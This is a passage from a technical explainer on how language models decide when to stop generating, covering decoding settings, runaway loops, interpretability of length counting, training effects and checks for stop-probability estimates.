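| Plain sampling | 0.04 | 25 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0037 | 273 |
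| Temperature 2 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Top-k of 3 | 0 | never stops |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0 | never stops |
| Min-p of 0.05 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | never stops |
| Minimum length of 10 tokens | 0 for 10 steps, then 0.04 | 35 |

At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.0121 and 0.0016. These add up to 0.4362, so the probability of EOS falls from 0.04 to 0.0016 / 0.4362, or about 0.0037. A top-p of 0.95 applied to the original probabilities removes EOS, because the three most probable tokens already total 0.96. A min-p of 0.05 applied to the same probabilities keeps EOS, because 0.04 is above the threshold of 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03.

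The same settings raise the chance of stopping when the model is already likely to stop. If EOS had the 0.60 probability instead, a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.83, top-p of 0.95 would raise it to 0.625, and greedy decoding would raise it to 1.

The order in which a program applies the settings also matters. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.95, a program that applies the temperature first gets probabilities of 0.43, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11. The first three total 0.89, which is below 0.95, so EOS stays in and the mean is 9 steps. A program that truncates first removes EOS, and the output never stops. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. The paper also reports how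 many tokens each rule kept per step in long stories by ten models, with temperature applied first. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 with a top-p of 0.9, and from 1 to 14 with a min-p of 0.1.

Enforcing a minimum length gives different outputs from sampling normally and discarding the short ones. In the two-branch example, the first word sets the stop probability to 0.5 (the short style) or 0.05 (the long style). With normal sampling, the answers that get past step 5 average 24.3 steps, and 96% of them are in the long style. If the program instead forbids stopping during the first five steps, half of the answers are still in the short style, and the mean is 5 + 11 = 16 steps.

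### Small chances over many steps

EOS is usually very unlikely in the middle of a sentence, but the small chances add up over many steps. Suppose that EOS has a probability of 0.001 at each of the first 99 steps of an answer, and 0.96 at step 100, where the answer is complete. Under plain sampling, 9.4% of outputs stop before step 100, because 0.999^99 is 0.906. Of the outputs that reach step 100, 4% continue past it.

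Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes EOS at each of the first 99 steps if more probable tokens cover 95% of the probability there. At step 100, EOS covers 95% by itself, so its probability becomes 1. Truncation therefore removes both the shorter and the longer outputs, and every output takes exactly 100 steps.

If a text never reaches such a point and EOS stays at 0.001 forever, plain sampling still ends 99.3% of outputs within 5,000 steps, because the small chances add up. After truncation, no output ever ends, because the truncation rule has set the stop probability to zero. Greedy decoding and typical truncation settings leave very few candidates at most steps, as the medians of 1 and 2 tokens at temperature 1 illustrate.

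### When an output is certain to end

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* shows that a model's output is guaranteed to end if the EOS probability is at least f(t) after every text that reaches step t, and the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … grows without limit (see the first section).

To see why, note that the chance of getting past step t is at most 1 − f(t), and that 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x). The chance of getting past the first n steps is therefore at most

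e^(−[f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)]),

which shrinks to zero as the sum grows.

The EOS probability can fall towards zero and still satisfy the condition. In one of the paper's examples, it is 1/(t + 1) at step t, which gives the same hazards as the evenly spread stop rates in the frailty model. But if it falls too fast, as with the hazards of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 in the first section, some outputs never end. So a positive EOS probability at every step doesn't guarantee that an output will end. It isn't required either, since an output is certain to end if EOS has a probability of 0.1 at every even step and 0 at every odd step.

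A model is certain to stop only if it can still reach a stop token from every text it can write. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads or tails with equal chance on the first toss. After heads, it can only land heads again. After tails, each further step gives another tails or ends the sequence, with equal chance. Half of all sequences therefore run forever, even though the other half end quickly.

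A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, cannot get stuck like this under plain sampling. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* proves that the scores a transformer converts into probabilities stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the EOS probability never falls below some positive constant. The same holds at any fixed temperature above zero, because dividing bounded scores by the temperature leaves them bounded. But the constant can be extremely small. If it were one in a billion, the mean length could still be a billion tokens.

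### Endless outputs from truncated decoding

Truncation removes this guarantee. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves, as its central theorem, that a model can be certain to end under plain sampling and certain to run forever under truncated decoding. The proof constructs a small network that always ranks EOS last but never gives it less than a fixed positive probability. Plain sampling therefore draws EOS eventually, while any rule that always drops the lowest-ranked token never can.

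Welleck and colleagues also found very long outputs in trained models. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on Wikipedia sentences and had them complete new ones. With greedy decoding, 12.4% of the continuations from one type of network and 1.5% from another reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training example. With plain sampling, no continuations were that long. A version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text reached a 500-token limit in 37.9% of its greedy continuations.

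One remedy they proposed is to keep EOS among the candidates at every step. Rescaling then never lowers its probability, so the guarantee for plain sampling still holds. In the four-token example, a top-k of 2 with EOS added back gives EOS a probability of 0.04 / 0.89, or about 0.045, so the mean length is about 22 steps.

Their other remedy, the self-terminating model, changes how the model calculates the EOS probability:

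EOS probability at step t = 1 − a_1 × a_2 × … × a_t.

The model computes each factor a, but none can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that the developer sets. The EOS probability can therefore only rise, and at step t it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With ε = 0.0025, this lower bound passes one half at step 277, so greedy decoding must select EOS by then. With this design, none of GPT-2's continuations reached 500 tokens, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

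A probability that can only rise is a poor match for language. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, point out that "I am a boy" may be a complete sentence or the start of a longer one. EOS should be likely after "boy" but unlikely again once the sentence has continued with "and". Their version keeps the rising lower bound, f_t = 1 − (1 − ε)^t, but lets the EOS probability move freely above it:

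EOS probability at step t = f_t + s_t × (1 − f_t),

where s_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates afresh at each step.

With ε = 0.00001, this design had a perplexity of 20.7 on GPT-2, the same as an ordinary model. But 23% of greedy outputs still reached 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference within the variation between training runs. This is because the formula's lower bound doesn't pass one half until about step 69,000 at this ε. Increasing ε to 0.0005 cut the share to 7% but raised the perplexity to 21.6. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but a bound strong enough to affect outputs of ordinary length makes the model's predictions worse.

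These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have generally kept the ordinary formula for EOS, and programs cut off runaway outputs at a token limit, which censors the lengths of those outputs.

### Runaway outputs in current models

Endless outputs are now rare under recommended settings, but they still occur. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran three models 30 times on each of 500 competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. Chen used the developers' recommended settings, which were a temperature of 0.6 for all three models and a top-p of 0.9 for Llama and 0.95 for the two Nemotron reasoning models.

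| Model | Median tokens | 99th percentile | Outputs at the limit, of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 463 | 2,039 | 6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 1,890 | 18,096 | 9 |
| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 2,249 | 22,804 | 16 |

Only 31 of the 45,000 outputs reached the limit, and 25 of those ended in text that repeated exactly. The limit is 32 times the 99th percentile of Llama's output lengths, so the six Llama outputs that reached it are not simply the far end of the usual range. These six add about 26 tokens to the model's mean length. If all six would have run forever, doubling the limit would add another 26, and the mean without a limit would be infinite. They also account for 60.2% of the sum of the squared lengths, so an estimate of the variance would depend mostly on whether the sample included one of them.

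Such outputs also take a long time to generate. The last 11 requests took 53.9% of the Llama model's running time. Chen had planned to include a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, but stopped its run after it slowed to about 1.2 requests per minute.

Loops are much more common with greedy decoding. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, and counted an output as a loop if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of its greedy outputs, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its outputs, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Harder problems caused more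 loops in most models.

Lists and other structured text are also prone to loops. Chen and Wang (2026) report in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that, under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its outputs when prompted for prose but in 21% when prompted for structured text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 7% and 16%. Anyone estimating the length of a JSON list should therefore expect that some lists will never close.

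### How truncation locks a loop

The survival formula also applies to loops. Once a model repeats a passage, the text that would continue the loop is fixed, so the chance of another full copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a repeated line has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the chance of another copy under plain sampling is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, and the loop continues for 3.4 more copies on average. With a top-p of 0.9, each of these tokens exceeds the threshold by itself, so the program drops every alternative and the loop never ends.

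Chen and Wang call a position locked when the decoding settings allow only the token that continues the loop. With a top-p above one half, a position locks exactly when that token's probability reaches the top-p value. Under greedy decoding, it locks when that token is the most probable one. Under plain sampling, it never locks. Applying a low temperature before truncation makes locking easier. For example, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, a probability of 0.823 before the temperature is applied is enough.

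Models become more confident in a passage each time they repeat it, which pushes the probabilities above these thresholds. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models sentences and short structured passages that repeated up to 200 times. With a top-p of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were locked with plain sampling. The repetitions were prepared in advance, so these figures show how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often models enter one.

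A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of an earlier passage. DRY reduced the rate of such extensions by 47%. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of matching tokens at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so its penalty stays small in JSON and short lines. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 167 looped with DRY on, and 150 of those reached the length limit. When Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of copies, only 34 outputs looped and none of them reached the limit.

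Repetition penalties can also cause the runaway outputs they are meant to prevent. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that under a strong general repetition penalty (1.30), 22 of one model's 30 outputs for a programming prompt ran to the maximum length as their syntax deteriorated. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

### How temperature changes measured length

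Temperature affects output length by changing both the stop probability after each text and which texts the model writes. The second effect can be larger, because a different choice of words may lead to a loop or a much longer argument.

Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 outputs per problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Loops became less common as the temperature rose in every reasoning model they tested. At high temperatures, loops had largely disappeared, but the two OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B.

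They argue that a higher temperature helps a model leave a loop without teaching it the correct next step. Suppose the training data contains the correct step 70% of the time and starting over 30% of the time, but the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others. It assigns each of the five steps a probability of 0.14 and starting over 0.30. Greedy decoding then starts over every time. At temperature 0.5, the model starts over 48% of the time, and at temperature 1, 30% of the time.

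Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a path-finding puzzle of this kind. At temperature 1, its outputs averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In another version, where the model's errors were small, the two averages were almost the same (29.6 and 29.9). Raising the temperature can therefore bring lengths back to normal when the model's errors are small, but not when it has failed to learn an important step.

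The experiments with real models do not separate the change in stop probabilities from the change in wording. They also kept each model's default top-k and top-p, and cut outputs off at about 30,000 tokens, so the measured length of a loop depends on that limit. They do show that lower temperatures do not always give shorter outputs. Roush and colleagues found that at a very high temperature of 2, with top-p, models wrote nonsense from the first paragraph. A stop probability learned from sensible text may be little help in predicting when such an output will end.

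### Recomputing the stop probability

Output length depends on the stop probability that the sampling program uses. Calculating this probability takes four steps, given the model's full probabilities.

1. Sample texts with the same settings as the outputs whose length is in question, and read the model's probabilities for all tokens at each step.
2. Apply any penalties, the temperature, truncation and the minimum length to these probabilities, in the same order as the sampling program.
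3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the new probabilities of the tokens in the stop set.

The earlier estimators then work unchanged. For stop-suppressed sampling, the program should apply the decoding settings before forbidding the stop tokens, because forbidding them first can change which other tokens truncation keeps. If only stop tokens remain after truncation, the path's weight drops to zero and the program can end the path.

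New decoding settings change how likely each text is, as well as the stop probabilities along it, so changing only the stop probabilities on texts sampled at temperature 1 is not enough. Weighting each text by its new probability divided by its old one would correct for this, but the weights soon become extremely uneven. In the four-token example, temperature 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.60 to 0.825. A run of 100 such tokens would have a weight of about 70 trillion, although the average weight is 1. Texts that truncation rules out would have a weight of zero. Sampling again usually takes much less computation.

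Some programs report token probabilities from before the decoding settings are applied, and others report them from after. A quick test is to set top-k to 2 and look at a step with several plausible continuations. If more than two tokens have a positive probability, the reported values are from before the settings and still need adjusting.

An interface that returns only the most likely tokens may be enough at low temperatures. In the earlier example, the returned tokens' probabilities add up to 0.97, and the smallest is 0.002. At temperature 0.5, the squares of all the missing probabilities add up to at most 0.03 × 0.002 = 0.00006, which is usually negligible. At temperature 2, the formula uses square roots. If 50,000 tokens are missing, the square roots of their probabilities could add up to anything from about 0.7 to 39, so the stop probability could be almost anywhere from its upper limit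 down to a small fraction of that limit.

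## How a model arrives at its stop probability

The model computes a stop probability before decoding settings adjust it. Its neural network turns the text so far, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the last step converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the next-token probabilities, including the stop probability.

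The stop probability therefore depends on how the stop token's score compares with the others. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, calls one such comparison the EOS margin:

m = (score of EOS) − (highest score of any other token).

Greedy decoding stops at the first step where the margin m, the EOS logit minus the highest other logit, is above zero. Under plain sampling, EOS is e^m times as likely as the most likely other token, so its probability is at most 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). With a margin of −10, this upper bound is about 0.00005. ThinkBrake's gap is the same quantity with the opposite sign, computed for the end-of-thinking token instead of EOS.

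The margin shows the result of the computation at one step, but not how the model reached it. Researchers have traced that process in some detail for line breaks in a commercial language model and for EOS in small networks that copy sequences.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. Predicting the line breaks in such text is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives each token as an ID number that doesn't indicate how many characters it has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

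Researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped the text at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, always breaking between words. For every width, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

In the paper's main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line should break. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Haiku's computation has four parts.

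1. Attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, count the characters in the current line. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for long or short tokens. The sum of these estimates is much more accurate than any one of them.
2. Other heads count the characters between earlier newlines, which gives the line width.
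3. A third group, the boundary heads, compares the two counts and responds when the line is nearly full. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together can.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word that the model is about to write. Some components raise the newline's score if the word is too long, and others lower it if the word just fits.

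A linear formula applied to the hidden state after the first two layers recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. To test whether Haiku uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it inside the model. Erasing the few dimensions of the hidden state that hold the count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they left the text as it was but replaced the count of 42 with the typical values for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the number of remaining characters had a similar effect.

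They also found text that disrupts the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the characters `@@`, which mark a new starting point in listings of code changes. Inserting `@@` into the "aluminum" example, without lengthening the line, disrupted the newline prediction. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs, mostly code symbols such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, greatly reduced the newline's probability. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to have larger effects. A stray symbol in a prompt can therefore change a model's line lengths even if the symbol has nothing to do with length.

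Haiku does not appear to calculate the newline probability by adding up the probabilities of next words too long for the remaining space. Under that method, if those words had a total probability of 0.6, the newline would get 0.6. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a prompt, the predicted words were quite different from those at the end of a wrapped line. A simple rule based on the remaining space and the length of the actual next word ranked a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. The study leaves open how the model handles several plausible next words of different lengths, or documents whose line width varies.

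### The same test in open models

T-Tech repeated part of the study with open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often a newline was the most likely token where the line should break, and how well a linear formula could recover the character count from each model's best layer.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | R² for the character count |
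|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

Size alone does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 got 20% of the newlines right, compared with 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, in particular how much wrapped text it contains.

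The two Pythia models also show that a readable count is not enough to predict newlines well. The count was about equally easy to read from both, but the larger model predicted nearly twice as many newlines correctly. The smaller one may be worse at estimating the line width, guessing the next word or combining the two. T-Tech did not change the count inside any of these models, so its results do not show how the models use the count.

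Even in the stronger models, a newline was far from certain at the places where lines should break, with an average probability of 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. The count was clearest in the first few layers of Haiku and between the third and eighteenth layers of the open models.

### A countdown in a small network

Dräger studied stopping in much smaller networks, where the whole computation can be followed. Each network reads a sequence of eight symbols and an instruction to copy it two, three or four times, then has to write the copies and end with EOS. The networks are recurrent, meaning they keep all their memory in a single hidden state, here 128 numbers, and update it at each step. They receive no input while writing, so the hidden state alone determines when they stop.

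Dräger trained five networks of a standard type, called tanh RNNs, and all of them learned to stop at the right step. Their hidden states contain the number of steps remaining. If n copies remain, including the current one, and the network has written p symbols of the current copy, this number is

8 × n − p.

For example, a network that has finished two of four copies has 16 symbols left to write, as does a network that has finished one of three. If both are copying the same sequence, their hidden states are nearly identical. The average distance between these matching states was about a sixth of the distance between states one copy apart.

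To test whether this information controls stopping, Dräger fitted a formula that changes the network's hidden state at the start of a copy into the state it would have with one fewer copy left, then let the network continue on its own. On new sequences, the network emitted EOS exactly one copy early in 99.5% of cases, and the whole output was correct in 94.4%. Adding the same average change to the hidden state for every sequence made 72.8% of outputs fully correct. When Dräger fitted the formula to mismatched sequences, no output was fully correct.

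A second type of network, a linear state-space model, solved the same task differently. Its hidden state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own fixed rate. While the network is copying, the pairs' effects on the EOS score largely cancel out. Near the right stopping time, they reinforce each other and the margin rises above zero. When Dräger rotated each pair by a different random angle, the networks still copied the symbols almost perfectly but stopped at the right time in less than 5% of cases. Adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state at the start of the output could set the number of copies to anything from one to five. Between 91% and 97% of these outputs were fully correct, although the networks' training had included no instructions to write one copy or five.

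These toy models differ from transformers, which can look back at the prompt and their own text at every step and so don't need to carry a countdown in one state. The task also specifies the length exactly, which most prompts don't. In a further set of RNNs trained on one to six copies, four learned the task, but only two of those four had states organised in this way for every number of copies.

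Larger recurrent networks have shown similar counting. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) describes a 2016 finding that one hidden unit in a translation network counted down as the network read the source sentence and counted back up as it generated the translation. The EOS probability spiked at about the time the unit returned to zero.

### A definite length behind a low stop probability

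Dräger's networks have 32 symbols left to write at the start of a four-copy output and 8 at the start of the last copy. The margin is negative at both points, and the networks don't select EOS, although the hidden state already determines when the output will end. Similarly, in text wrapped at 50 characters, a newline is very unlikely after either 10 or 30 characters because the next word easily fits, even though the end of the line is much closer at 30.

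A low stop probability means that the output is unlikely to end at this step, but it gives little information about how many steps remain. Suppose the stop probability is 0.0001 both 32 steps and 8 steps before the end. If we treated it as a constant hazard, we would predict another 10,000 steps in both cases. The survival formula avoids this mistake because it also uses the hazards at later steps, including the one where the stop probability jumps.

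Hidden states in transformers also contain information about output length well before the output ends. *How Much is Left?* (July 2026) tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary questions and problems, a linear formula applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted the output's length with 12% to 43% less error than always guessing the median. Shifting the hidden state in the direction given by such a formula changed Llama-3.1-8B's mean answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. This does not show that the model normally uses the information, so the paper does not call it a plan.

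*LARFT* (2026) reports that the number of tokens written so far is readable from the second layer onwards, while information about the final length appears mainly from around the tenth. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which mostly studied Qwen models, found that the amount of reasoning can be predicted from the hidden states for the question alone. It also found directions in the hidden state that change this amount. The paper proposes that they may do so by raising or lowering the score of the end-of-thinking token, which would link the length information to the stop probability.

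### What training asks of the stop token

A language model first learns to stop by predicting existing texts. At each position, the training program applies a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. At the end of a text, the next token is the stop token, EOS, so the penalty is −log p, where p is the stop probability. At every earlier position, P is (1 − p) × q, where q is the probability of the actual next token given that the model doesn't stop, so the penalty includes −log(1 − p).

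Suppose that a fraction f of the training texts that reach a certain point end there. The average penalty for the stop decision is then

−f × log p − (1 − f) × log(1 − p).

The slope of the expected training loss is zero when f/p = (1 − f)/(1 − p), which means that p, the model's stop probability, equals f, the fraction of the time that text ends in that context. Ideal training would therefore give calibrated stop probabilities. For example, text would end at 20% of the places where the model gives a stop probability of 0.2.

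Training does little to correct errors in small stop probabilities. Suppose the correct value is 0.001 at each of 500 steps, but the model gives 0.002. With natural logarithms, the error adds only about 0.0003 to the average penalty per token. That would be almost impossible to notice in a total of about 3.0 per token, as for the GPT-2 model with a perplexity of 20.9 described earlier. Yet the error raises the share of outputs that end within 500 steps from 39% to 63%.

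Poor calibration makes a model worse at predicting where people stop, but it does not distort estimates of the model's own output lengths. If a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.9 where people stop 60% of the time, its own texts still end there 90% of the time.

In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) found an error of this kind in translation systems. They gave six systems the first part of a human translation and checked the systems' predictions for the next token. EOS was much more poorly calibrated than other common tokens. When one English–German system predicted EOS with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. The older recurrent systems gave EOS too much probability, while the transformer gave it too little. Kumar and Sarawagi suggested that the systems kept poor track of how much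 of the source sentence they had translated. Their correction lowered the EOS probability when much of the sentence was still untranslated.

These figures may not apply to current chat models, which are much larger and go through further training, often including reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards whole outputs and does not require the stop probability to match how often people stop.

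### Why the most probable output can be empty

A translation model's most probable output can be no text at all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the most probable translation of each sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was an immediate EOS.

An empty output can be more likely than a correct translation even when the stop probability at the first step is tiny. Shi, Xiao and Knight report that in a German–English system, the average log-probability per token of a correct translation was −0.51. At that average, a 20-token translation has a total log-probability of about −10.2, or one chance in 27,000. The log-probability of EOS at the first step was −9.41, or one chance in 12,000, so the empty output is more than twice as likely as this particular translation. But sampling would almost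 never produce an empty output, because nearly all of the probability is spread across the many possible full translations.

Part of the cause was label smoothing, a training technique that discourages full confidence in the correct token. Without it, the 20-token translation had a log-probability of about −8.0, compared with −8.94 for the empty output. Shi, Xiao and Knight found that using one EOS token for all lengths was another cause. Training a model to give this token a high score at common lengths also raises its score at the first step, even if no training text is empty. When they used a different EOS token for each length, the share of empty translations from a wide search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

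Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model could be bad. For example, there might be 2^100 equally good ways to write an abstract, each with a probability of about 10^(−30). If one training example in a trillion is one of ten faulty texts, each faulty text is far more probable than any good one, even though the model would write a faulty text only once in a trillion attempts.

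They also found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with the base model LLaMA-7B, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuning data always contained full answers, which should lower the stop probability at the first step. Tuning can also concentrate the probability on fewer answers, as Ansari found for random numbers, which would make a full answer more likely to outrank the empty one. The percentages do not show how much each effect contributed.

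The most probable output is unreliable for estimating length because it can have zero tokens even when almost every sampled output has hundreds.

### Training with and without an end token

Learning when to stop can also affect what a model writes beyond the lengths it was trained on. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same texts, one with an EOS at the end of each text and one without, and tested both on longer texts.

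One task was to close nested brackets correctly in sequences ten times as long as the training examples. With up to six levels of nesting, the network trained without EOS scored 0.98 and the one trained with it scored 0.68. On a task that turns commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions, the researchers forced both networks to write outputs of the correct length. In the standard version, where training outputs had at most 22 actions, the recurrent network's accuracy was 61% without EOS and 18% with it. The gap was smaller for a transformer, at 58% without EOS and 53% with it, and there was no consistent difference in German-to-English translation.

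The hidden states suggest why. In the bracket task, the states of networks trained with EOS depended strongly on position in the sequence, as if they encoded the distance to the usual end. Beyond the training lengths, these states drifted into regions where the network no longer worked properly. In the command task, the hidden state of the network trained with EOS stopped changing once EOS became the most likely token. With EOS forbidden, the network then often repeated its last action or wrote unrelated ones.

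This also matters for stop-suppressed sampling, because the stop probabilities past a text's natural end may depend on habits that training never tested.

### How further training changes stopping

Leaving the stop token (EOS) out of further training can lower the probability a model gives it where the text should end. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) describes a method for adapting a model to write medical reports. Versions trained without EOS gave it a low probability even where the reference report ended. Including EOS in training produced a clear peak at that point. Giving it extra weight made overlong reports less common but caused more reports to end too early.

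Further training can also move the stop probability to a different token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. The base models put most of their stop probability on an end-of-text token, while the versions tuned for chat gave more of it to an end-of-turn marker. Both versions of Gemma 3 officially accept the same two stop tokens, so the difference shows only in the probabilities.

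The mismatch caused trouble in on-policy distillation, a method where a smaller "student" model writes an answer and a "teacher" model scores each token. Training then changes the student's probability for that token according to

A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.8 at the end of an answer. The teacher is also likely to stop there, but it gives that token 0.001 and the end-of-turn marker 0.9. If the student writes the end-of-text token, A is log(0.001 / 0.8), or about −6.7, so training pushes the student's probability of stopping there strongly down. If both stop tokens count as one, A is log(0.901 / 0.8), or about +0.12, and training pushes that probability slightly up.

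In the experiment, the student was a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. It gave the teacher's preferred marker a probability of only about 10^(−11), so it almost never wrote the marker and had no chance to learn it. During training, the probability it gave its own stop token at the end of its outputs fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Many outputs ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens, often repeating themselves long after reaching the correct answer.

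Accepting both tokens as stops during sampling barely helped, because the student still almost never produced the second one. Adding the two tokens' probabilities in the training formula kept output lengths much closer to the teacher's, and this also worked for Llama and Gemma. Comparing the stop probabilities of a base model and its tuned version requires the same addition.

Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained students from intermediate versions of another model, K2-Horizon. One student adopted the teacher's stop token, but later in training its outputs grew longer again and its stop probability collapsed. A mismatch between stop tokens could not explain this second increase, and its cause is still unknown.

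## How the estimates compare with sampled lengths

An estimate made from stop probabilities must match the lengths of the model's own outputs, apart from sampling error, because both describe the same random process. A larger mismatch means there is a mistake. Only measurement can show how widely the lengths spread and how long their tail is, and the published measurements disagree.

Both the estimates and the sampled length frequencies are approximations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that calculating the exact probability that an output ends at a given length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The proof constructs a model that writes a random true or false value for each of m variables. The model stops at step m + 1 if the values satisfy the formula, and otherwise writes one more token and stops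 at step m + 2. The probability of stopping at step m + 1 is the share of all combinations that satisfy the formula, so anyone who could calculate it exactly could also count the solutions.

### A sum that must average 1

For complete outputs sampled in the usual way, the stop probabilities along each output, including the one at the step where it stopped, can be added up. This sum varies between outputs, but its average must be 1. If a token limit cuts some outputs off, their sums up to the limit still count in the average, which must then equal the share of outputs that finished.

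The proof takes two lines:

- At any step that an output reaches, the stop probability p is the expected number of stops at that step, because the output stops once with probability p and otherwise not at all.
- Adding this up over all steps, the average sum equals the average number of stops per output, which is 1 if every output ends and the share of finished outputs if there is a limit.

In survival analysis, the cumulative hazard is the running total of a hazard. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines it for continuous time as the integral of the hazard. For a single output, the equivalent is the sum of the stop-token probabilities at each position.

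In a finite sample, the average of the outputs' summed stop probabilities will not be exactly 1. For complete outputs, the variance of the sum is 1 minus the expected sum of the squared stop probabilities, so it is at most 1. The standard error of the average over N outputs is therefore at most 1/√N, or 0.071 for 200 outputs and 0.01 for 10,000. With a token limit, 1 is subtracted from the sum for each finished output, and the sums for the others are left unchanged. The resulting values have an expected average of 0, and the same bound on the standard error applies.

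The direction and size of a failure help identify the mistake. Several rows of the next table use the earlier example in which EOS has probability 0.04 at every step.

| Mistake | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| The stop set lacks the token that the model uses to end its replies | Close to 0 |
| The stop set for whole outputs includes line breaks | Too high, by 3 for an output that passes ten places where a line break has a probability of 0.3 |
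| The program samples at temperature 0.5, but the probabilities are for temperature 1 | 273 steps × 0.04 = 10.9 |
| The program samples at temperature 2, but the probabilities are for temperature 1 | 9 steps × 0.04 = 0.36 |
| The sum leaves out the step where the output stopped | 0.96 here, but close to 0 for a model that stops decisively |
| The average leaves out unfinished outputs | 0.42 instead of 1, with a hazard of 0.01 and a limit of 100 tokens |

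In the last row, 63% of outputs finish within the limit, and the average over all outputs is 0.63, as it should be. The average over finished outputs alone is 0.42 because they are the ones that happened to stop early.

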